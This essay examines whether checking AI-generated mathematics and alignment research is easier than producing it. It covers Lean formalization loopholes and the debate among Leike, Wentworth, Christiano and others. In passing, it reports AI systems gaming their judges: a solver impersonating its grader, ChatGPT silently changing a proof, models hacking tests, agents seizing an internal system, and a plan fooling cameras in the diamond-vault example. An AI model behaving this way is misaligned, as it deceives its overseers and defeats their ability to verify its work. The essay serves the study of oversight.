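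If all the referees worked for both days, they spent about a day and a half of expert time on each solution. The mathematicians who set the problems had needed between a few hours and several months to solve them, so for most problems checking took much less human time than producing. But one of the systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, wrote all ten of its solutions for $117, so checking them cost more than producing them. When people say that checking is easier, they usually mean easier than it would be for people to do the work, and this stays true however cheap the machine's work becomes. A company with a limited supply of experts will still be able to produce far more proofs than those experts can check.

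The solutions were also unpleasant to check. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading such a solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems proved routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest ones. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" without giving them or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

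One solution to a problem in probability rested on a lemma that the system presented as a consequence of earlier work. The three referees couldn't find the lemma in the sources cited and constructed a counterexample to it, and all three recommended rejection. As with naysayer proofs, one counterexample was enough to invalidate the whole argument. But the organisers did not plant errors, so nobody knows how many flaws the referees missed in the solutions they passed.

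Even simple mistakes can go unnoticed for a while. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, a little under half of them with some Lean code. By the middle of November, three of the papers without Lean code had been withdrawn because of a sign error, according to Xena. Lean's kernel would have rejected the error if the proofs had been formalized.

Experts can nevertheless come to understand an AI-written argument well enough to improve it. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and researchers had assumed no method could lower the exponent. They had made a similar assumption about finding the shortest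 route between every pair of n places, for which a simple method takes about n³ steps.

An internal Anthropic model found a proof that both assumptions were false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the proof and strengthened its results, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gains are tiny: ignoring constant factors, the 1.9992 exponent saves less than 2% of the work on a list of a billion numbers. Simplifying and strengthening a proof requires following it closely, so this is good evidence that people can understand important work they did not produce. The two researchers, however, were specialists in this kind of problem and had a written argument to study.

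### Proving something other than what people meant

A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. A misstated theorem is the closest thing in mathematics to a flawed objective, and a proof that relies on the misstatement is equivalent to exploiting that flaw.

Xena illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An author might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and forget that Lean counts 0 among them. The statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and an AI system asked to settle it could disprove it in one line without disproving the actual theorem. A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the mistake by reading two lines of code. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher,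 2026) shows that Anthropic's formal proof avoids the mistake by requiring all three numbers to be positive.

Problem 124 on a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks when every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. Erdős posed it in more than one paper and sometimes left out a condition that made it hard. Without that condition, the number 1 counts as a power, and the answer follows from a known result. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved this easier version in Lean. Within days, mathematicians discussing the proof pointed out that it left the harder question unanswered.

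The loophole had been in print since the 1990s, but apparently nobody noticed it until an AI used it. People had missed the flaw when they read the problem statement, but they recognised it soon after seeing what the statement allowed, which is how the show-and-judge test is supposed to work. It helped that the problem was short and that the people discussing it knew what Erdős intended.

Recognition is harder when the statement is long. On his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. He thought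 the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

That evidence covers only one kind of error. If a wrong definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false, and the system could not have proved it. But if a definition were too loose and covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would be easier to prove. A successful proof doesn't rule out this second error, which would benefit a system looking for the easiest route.

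A person may also assume that the code proves more than it does. OpenAI has Lean code for 290 theorems, and Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Anyone who compares the paper with the code can see the difference, but a reader who knows only that the paper comes with Lean code may not think to compare them.

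A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it is meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and returned a valid proof. Checking that proof in Lean confirmed the statement but did not reveal the error in the original argument.

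Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof still needs ordinary review because Lean's kernel checked a different argument.

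They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts. This limit applies to methods that must handle every possible text, like the limits Turing and Rice proved for programs. Authors can avoid much of the difficulty by writing precisely. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians needed to translate only one sentence faithfully.

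### Why the checking was cheap

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was exact, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century and a half. They had written it in Lean before anyone had a proof, so the proposer couldn't change the wording to suit its proof. A machine could then check every step without understanding any of them. Nobody had to predict the consequences of accepting the proof, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on events in the world.

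Developers can also give an AI system an exact objective, such as a rule that counts smiling faces. Such a rule can be as precise as anything in Lean and still leave out what people care about, like the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that failed to exclude zero. A mathematician can compare a formal theorem with a meaning that other mathematicians already share, but people have no comparably precise account of a good outcome to compare an objective with.

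The mechanical checker could confirm that an outcome scores high on the objective, but someone still has to judge whether people would value it. An AI system might prove in Lean that a plan leads to a certain result in a model of the economy or the human body. Every kernel could accept the proof, but kernels cannot check whether the model matches the world, so the plan could still fail if the model omitted something that mattered.

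## Where alignment researchers disagree, and on what assumptions

A program could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can write "this training method will keep the next model honest" as a theorem for a program to check. People have to judge most alignment research by reading it, running experiments and arguing. Some researchers still want AI systems to do most of this research while people judge the results. Jan Leike made the best-known case for that plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, and each of the main objections is to a different assumption behind it.

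### Leike's case for handing over the research

Leike wants people to build one AI system that can make progress on alignment faster than they can. He doesn't ask for a permanent solution to alignment. The system's most urgent job would be to make its successor more aligned than itself. It would not need internet access, a long memory or goals of its own. It would not need to be fully trustworthy, because people would throw away any work they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

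The plan therefore depends on evaluation being easier than generation, and Leike looks for support well beyond computer science. Spectators can tell who is winning a match and admire a good move that few of them could play. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. If those assessments were worthless, Leike argues, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that didn't bother with them would do better. (Sport is a selected example, since people design the rules so that everyone can see who won.)

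He admits that none of this proves the same about alignment research. But if a sound proposal were as hard to recognise as to invent, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI company would have to find the solution for itself. The difficulty would affect human research as much as AI research.

Leike also lists exceptions to the claim that checking is easier than producing. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to recognise the encrypted picture as one. Work that someone has built to mislead may be much harder to judge than honest work, and even Go programs that play better than any human have simple, exploitable weaknesses. He adds the backdoor hidden in a program's random numbers, and code that is too dangerous to run before someone has reviewed it. An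 honest assistant would rarely cause these last kinds of problem, but a system trying to deceive its judges would look for them.

### "Easier" and "easy"

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano believes checking is generally easy, which is a stronger claim than that checking is easier than producing. Wentworth believes checking is generally hard. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. For example, he has often sat at a desk until his neck hurt, and only then realised that the screen had been making him hold his neck at an awkward angle. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem when people outsource alignment research to AI.

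Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the post had replaced the claim "verification is easier than generation" with "verification is easy". Hidden faults in a refrigerator count against the first claim only if it would be easier to build a better refrigerator from scratch than to notice the faults. Another critic pointed out that people can tell whether a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one.

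Shah is right about what the slogan means. But even if checking is easier than producing, it may still be too hard for a judge with limited time. It may also need different resources. A company that buys more computers to generate research can't quickly hire more experts to read it.

Shah's case for delegation hardly relies on the slogan that checking is easier than producing. Shah assumes that AI progress continues at a pace alignment researchers can't change, and that they have systems twice as smart as themselves and must align the next ones, which will be four times as smart. If the current systems are misaligned, more research by humans alone probably won't change much, so little is lost by delegating. If they are aligned, using them improves the odds of aligning the next ones.

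Shah's argument leaves out systems that mean no harm but make unnoticed mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (UK AISI, 2026) warns that automated research will contain systematic, undetected errors, and that people may combine even correct results into an overconfident assessment of safety. A company that would otherwise have waited might then go ahead. Shah's argument also takes the pace of progress as given, and he acknowledges that the difficulty of checking affects whether people should work on slowing AI down.

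Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, rejected Wentworth's account of Christiano altogether. According to Xu, Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy or that delegation is fundamentally viable. Xu said Christiano takes hiring seriously because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job.

Christiano's own comments support Xu. In a 2022 discussion of Leike's plan, he listed several ways that delegating alignment could fail, including that people might be unable to tell what counts as progress. He thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. Wentworth said that his post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, was not an attempt to state Christiano's view as Christiano would. A commenter under the post added that Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion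 of AI safety after joining the US government, so his published writings may not reflect his current beliefs.

### One property that nobody can check

One critic accused Wentworth of defending the claim that some properties are hard to check while relying on the much stronger claim that most important ones are. Wentworth answered that a single property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. His examples of properties that might qualify were whether a system strategically deceives its developers, whether it will build another AI, and whether it applies ideas such as "human" and "dead" to new situations as people would.

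Under this argument, safety does not rise in proportion to the number of necessary properties a judge can check. If the judge can check 99 of 100, the proposer can satisfy those 99, and whether the outcome is safe still depends on the last one.

Xu replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, and developers can check for some of them. Each check also provides evidence about whether a training process tends to produce deceptive systems. If developers find simple forms of deception, they can change the training or stop producing such systems until they understand the problem better. They can also use the simple cases to guide research into a model's internal workings, which might reveal more complicated forms of deception.

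But Xu thought that merely filtering out the deceptive systems developers can detect had a fairly low chance of working, because people understood these systems so poorly. If developers are committed to building a powerful AI, he wrote, what matters is the probability that it contains something fatal they can't find.

A participant had guessed that Xu would give this strategy more than a 30% chance and Wentworth less than 5%. After reading Xu's answer, the participant concluded that the ease of checking explained little of Xu and Wentworth's disagreement. Xu's hope depends on developers stopping when they find deception, and the participant thought a company would more likely than not deploy many deceptive systems anyway. OpenAI gave some support to that fear in July 2026, when it continued training the agents that had taken control of its internal system.

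### Proposals selected to persuade

Training makes the judge's task harder, because rewarding a system for alignment research that reviewers like also rewards it for fooling them. Wentworth argued that evaluation is not really easier than generation when this incentive is the main problem.

A commenter on Leike's plan illustrated the worry with invented numbers. In the example, 2²⁰⁰ of all possible 10,000-bit texts (about 200 words each) are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct. For every correct proposal, about 10³⁰ others only look correct. A system that chose at random among the convincing proposals would practically never choose a correct one.

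More careful review would reduce the number of convincing proposals. The commenter guessed that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might pass the quick reviews used in training, 2²⁵⁰ might pass a day of review by Christiano, 2²⁰⁰ a month and 2¹⁵⁰ five years. By these guesses, even five years of review would leave about a quadrillion wrong proposals for each right one. Wentworth made the same argument without numbers. He argued that being good is a complicated condition on top of looking good, so the proposals that meet both conditions are exponentially fewer than those that only have to look good.

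Christiano replied that this reasoning applies just as well to a human author. It implies that almost everything a person might write that looks like good alignment work is persuasive but bad, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". He preferred to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic humans with the necessary skills. Fooling reviewers who spend little time is obviously easier than doing good work. If the review is long and equally well-informed critics can point out holes, he thought doing good work would quickly become easier, though this depends on the kind of work.

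Wentworth answered that human authors can examine the thinking that led to their own proposals, so they can trust the process as well as the result. People also find it harder to fake a train of thought than a conclusion. But an AI system may think so differently from people that inventing a plausible train of thought is easier for it than following one.

Christiano's deeper objection was that the counting argument leads to the same conclusion no matter how good the judge is, unless the judge is almost perfect. He thought this was obviously wrong, and Wentworth agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement.

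Knowing how many bad proposals exist doesn't settle the dispute, because we can't infer from that number which proposal a system will write. Another commenter suggested training systems to imitate current alignment research instead of rewarding them for approval, which would leave them about as misleading as human researchers. Experiments that train systems on approval support both sides. The mathematics solver described earlier learned to impersonate its judge, as Wentworth would expect. But adding a critic kept its accuracy near the peak, which fits Christiano's view.

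*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes 100 kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers always catch 99 kinds and never catch the other. At first, they catch 99% of its mistakes. If training then penalises every mistake they catch until only the uncaught kind remains, they catch none, even though they are as good at reviewing as before.

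Pessimists worry about small error rates because of a different calculation. Suppose there are 1,000 exploits, and a judge has the same small, independent chance of missing each.

| Chance of missing each exploit | Chance of missing at least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

A judge would need a miss rate of at most one in 100,000 to have a 99% chance of catching every exploit. The medical reviewers in the earlier studies missed more than two thirds of the planted errors.

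The result depends heavily on the exploits being independent. If they are all variations on one trick, a judge who understands the trick catches all of them, and the chance of missing any could be as low as 1% in the first row. The calculation also assumes that the proposer tries every exploit, which a strong optimiser might do but an honest assistant would not.

### Help from other AI systems

Leike accepted much of this criticism and, in his reply, separated a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought ordinary training on human feedback would be enough for his plan if this were true. He considered it unlikely, though he wasn't certain that it would be false for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. His weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better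 at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

Leike wants to apply this claim through *recursive reward modelling*. People first train AI systems on tasks they can judge alone. Those systems then help people judge harder tasks, such as finding the bugs in a long program. People use the resulting judgements to train better systems, which help with tasks that are harder still. At each stage, the people and their assistants need an advantage over a similarly smart system that generates the work. The process has to work long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, though Leike doesn't expect it to work forever.

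Wentworth's reaction to HCH, a related model from Christiano, was to "run away screaming". As Wentworth describes it, a person does a little work and delegates smaller questions to AI systems, which do the same until the questions are small enough to answer immediately. He thinks delegation usually goes badly, so a tree of delegations repeats the problem at every branch. A commenter disputed Wentworth's description, saying HCH is an abstract construction for thought experiments.

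An assistant's objections are useful, but its silence, like a naysayer's, doesn't prove that the work is sound. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptography and digital currency, described people looking for hidden flaws and counterarguments, which may have hidden flaws of their own. At some point they must stop and "hit the run button", and he asked how they would know that it was safe.

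Leike's answer is to reject anything that lacks evidence. Suppose a system writes code that works only if a certain number is prime. The system reliably predicts whether numbers are prime but can't explain its predictions. An assistant points out that there is no evidence, so people discard the code, whether the prediction is right or the system deliberately inserted a bug. People may therefore have to use slower code even when the faster code was correct. Leike thinks that alignment research can accept a large loss of performance for safety, since it doesn't have to compete with other products in a market.

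He also argued that rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, because people can use more computing power to generate more proposals. This argument holds only if the judge accepts a very small share of the bad proposals. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is good, and the judge accepts half of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, the judge accepts 50 good and 999 bad. Generating ten times as many proposals multiplies both numbers by ten, so about 95% of the accepted proposals are still bad.

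UK AISI also sees a difficulty in combining evidence. Suppose five AI reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times, but if they always make the same mistakes, all five will miss it 20% of the time. AISI notes that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more alike than the work of different people. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the forum version of the paper, existing protocols such as debate and recursive reward modelling may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

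### Plans whose consequences nobody can foresee

So far, the judge has only needed to understand the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that predicting what a plan will do in the world is much harder. He has in mind a plan powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

1. If people knew how to carry out such a plan, they could do so now. The AI's plan must therefore use something it knows about the world and they don't.
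2. People who lack this knowledge can't work out all the plan's consequences.
3. If people could foresee every effect of the AI's actions, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that domain. They couldn't do this even for a human who was as smart as they were and trying to fool them.

He concludes that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and possible for people to check before they use it.

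The second step doesn't hold for every kind of output. If an AI wrote a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a program could check it even if no person knew how to prove it. But a theorem has no effects of its own, and Yudkowsky's argument is about outputs whose effects depend on a world people only partly understand.

Christiano answered in a list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, published the same month. He thought the claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking is much easier than producing in nearly every field of research and development. He also rejected the idea that safety requires one decisive act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research and demonstrating risks convincingly. People could then judge many modest contributions instead of one enormous plan. He expected that by the time an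 AI could overpower humanity with advanced nanotechnology, earlier systems would already have transformed research or caused disasters in less exotic ways.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about timing. Yudkowsky expects that a system smart enough to help with alignment will also be smart enough to be dangerous. Christiano didn't find this compelling, but he gave roughly even odds that AI systems would start rapidly improving themselves before they made comparable progress on alignment.

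Beren Millidge says in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that people rarely mistake bad situations for good ones. He and Yudkowsky could both be right, because Millidge is describing how people judge a situation once they know what it is, while Yudkowsky doubts that they can find out what situation a plan will produce. Millidge also blames most human problems on people not knowing what they want or being unable to achieve it, and people who don't know what they want will have trouble judging even an accurate description of a situation.

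Experience with technology gives Yudkowsky some support. A commenter on Wentworth's post listed zeppelins, supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil as ideas that looked good until people had built and sold them, sometimes for decades. Even after a product fails, people may not be able to tell why. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if each of 100 workers does their job correctly. If it fails, the worker who made one connector can't tell whether the connector was to blame.

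Christiano expects better feedback in alignment. He thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in advance, on a small scale, and measure whether their remedies work. If deceptive AI turns out to be a problem, he thinks it more likely than not that they can study it the same way. This approach depends on the small cases resembling the large ones.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano also helped write the best-known example of a judge who can't see what happened. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center described an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the vault's machinery and can carry out plans too complicated for people to follow, so they approve a plan if the cameras would show the diamond still on its stand afterwards.

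But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A plan that allowed this would produce the same video as a plan that protected the diamond. More cameras would make the trick harder, but a capable enough system might find a plan that fools all of them. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object fooled a single camera in the same way.

The AI, which has to predict the effects of its plans in detail, may well know that the diamond is gone. So researchers could train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They would use cases in which they were sure of the answer and reward it for being correct. Two ways of answering would do equally well in that training:

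- It could report what it knows about the diamond.
- It could work out what a person watching the video would believe, and say that.

The answers differ only when the cameras mislead people. Those are the cases the researchers care about, but they can't train on them because they don't know the right answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting a system to report the information it has.

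In the vault example, anyone would understand the theft if an honest witness described it, but nobody does. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that everyone will die because people fail to solve this problem, which is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's picture of him as someone who finds checking easy.

Leike discusses a version in which an AI system designs a new drug. The system predicts biological processes very well but can't explain them, and people and their assistants can't tell from the design whether the drug is safe. They can run trials, but these won't detect a side effect that takes many years to appear. Leike accepts that recursive reward modelling would struggle here, but he doubts that such cases will matter much for alignment research, because his team had trouble finding clear examples of models that detected flaws without reporting them. He was writing in 2022,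 however, about models much weaker than people at most kinds of research.

### Mathematics, cryptography or philosophy

Leike's position depends on people being able to judge alignment research in particular, so it matters which fields that research resembles. Christiano saw "massive gaps" between recognising good work and producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but a small gap in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle, though he thought the gap varied greatly between its strands.

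Wentworth thought checking is easy in some fields because they have found robust mathematical definitions of the things they study. When such definitions are missing, checking is hard even in physics. Alignment doesn't yet have them for ideas such as human values. Christiano replied that people can also recognise a good definition more easily than they can invent one.

Leike worried that a person with a sound alignment proposal would be unable to convince anyone. Dai expected the opposite problem, that unsound proposals would convince people too easily. Dai used the example of cryptography, where practitioners expect opponents to look for flaws, to argue that people accept informal arguments too readily. Writing an argument in formal terms only partly helps, since people still need an informal argument that the formal terms capture what they care about.

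Christiano said there was basically no question that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than devising one. Dai responded with the example of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. Cryptographers spent decades learning which attacks a cipher must resist, and Dai guessed that designing AES itself took perhaps a tenth of that effort. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. Dai suggested that if cryptographers ever learned to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, finding one would be trivial compared with the work they had already done.

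Christiano counted only the work of judging one cipher with the knowledge cryptographers already have, while Dai also counted the work of acquiring that knowledge. Someone reviewing a new cipher today can rely on decades of earlier work. Alignment researchers have had much less time to learn what to look for, and Dai thought philosophy might be a closer comparison than cryptography.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, divides alignment research into different kinds of work in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He asks how people could evaluate each kind, instead of making a single comparison between checking and producing for the whole field.

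- Empirical research includes experiments on whether a training method reduces lying. People can repeat the experiments and test their predictions, as in other sciences.
- Formal research produces theorems, which people or programs can check step by step.
- Conceptual research includes arguments about whether a training method could produce a system that hides its goals, or whether a safety test would reveal one. Neither experiments nor proofs can settle many of these questions, so people have to weigh the arguments.

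Carlsmith considers conceptual work the hardest to evaluate and therefore the hardest to hand over safely. But he thinks automated empirical research could help with it, for example by testing oversight methods or finding ways to read a model's internal reasoning. People might then judge a conceptual argument partly by how the system produced it. They would still need to know that such methods worked on questions without known answers.

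A piece of work can also be easy to judge at one level and hard at another. A commenter on Wentworth's post said they got lost when a colleague wrote the next few lines of a program, but could quickly review the colleague's finished change. It was harder to judge whether the company should have built that feature, and harder still to judge whether it was pursuing the right product. Likewise, an AI system's experiment could be easy to repeat even if nobody can tell whether it was the right one to run.

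The most recent statements focus more on which tasks people can supervise. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike acknowledges that several earlier models lied or hacked their tests, and that researchers have made little progress on supervising hard tasks that have no clear measure of success. He still thinks that alignment looks increasingly solvable, and that researchers may be able to automate alignment research without first making that progress. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described using language models to research scalable oversight.

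UK AISI's paper, published in May, disagrees about the hard tasks. It argues that agents doing alignment research must learn to do them reliably, and that training on human approval is not enough because approval doesn't show that the work is correct. It describes two main ways forward. One is to improve oversight, perhaps by dividing hard tasks into parts that people can judge. The other is to train agents on tasks that people can supervise and rely on good behaviour carrying over to the rest. In 2022, Leike wanted to avoid relying on the second, which he compared to "flying blind". If people no longer evaluate the work, they can't tell when the good behaviour stops carrying over.
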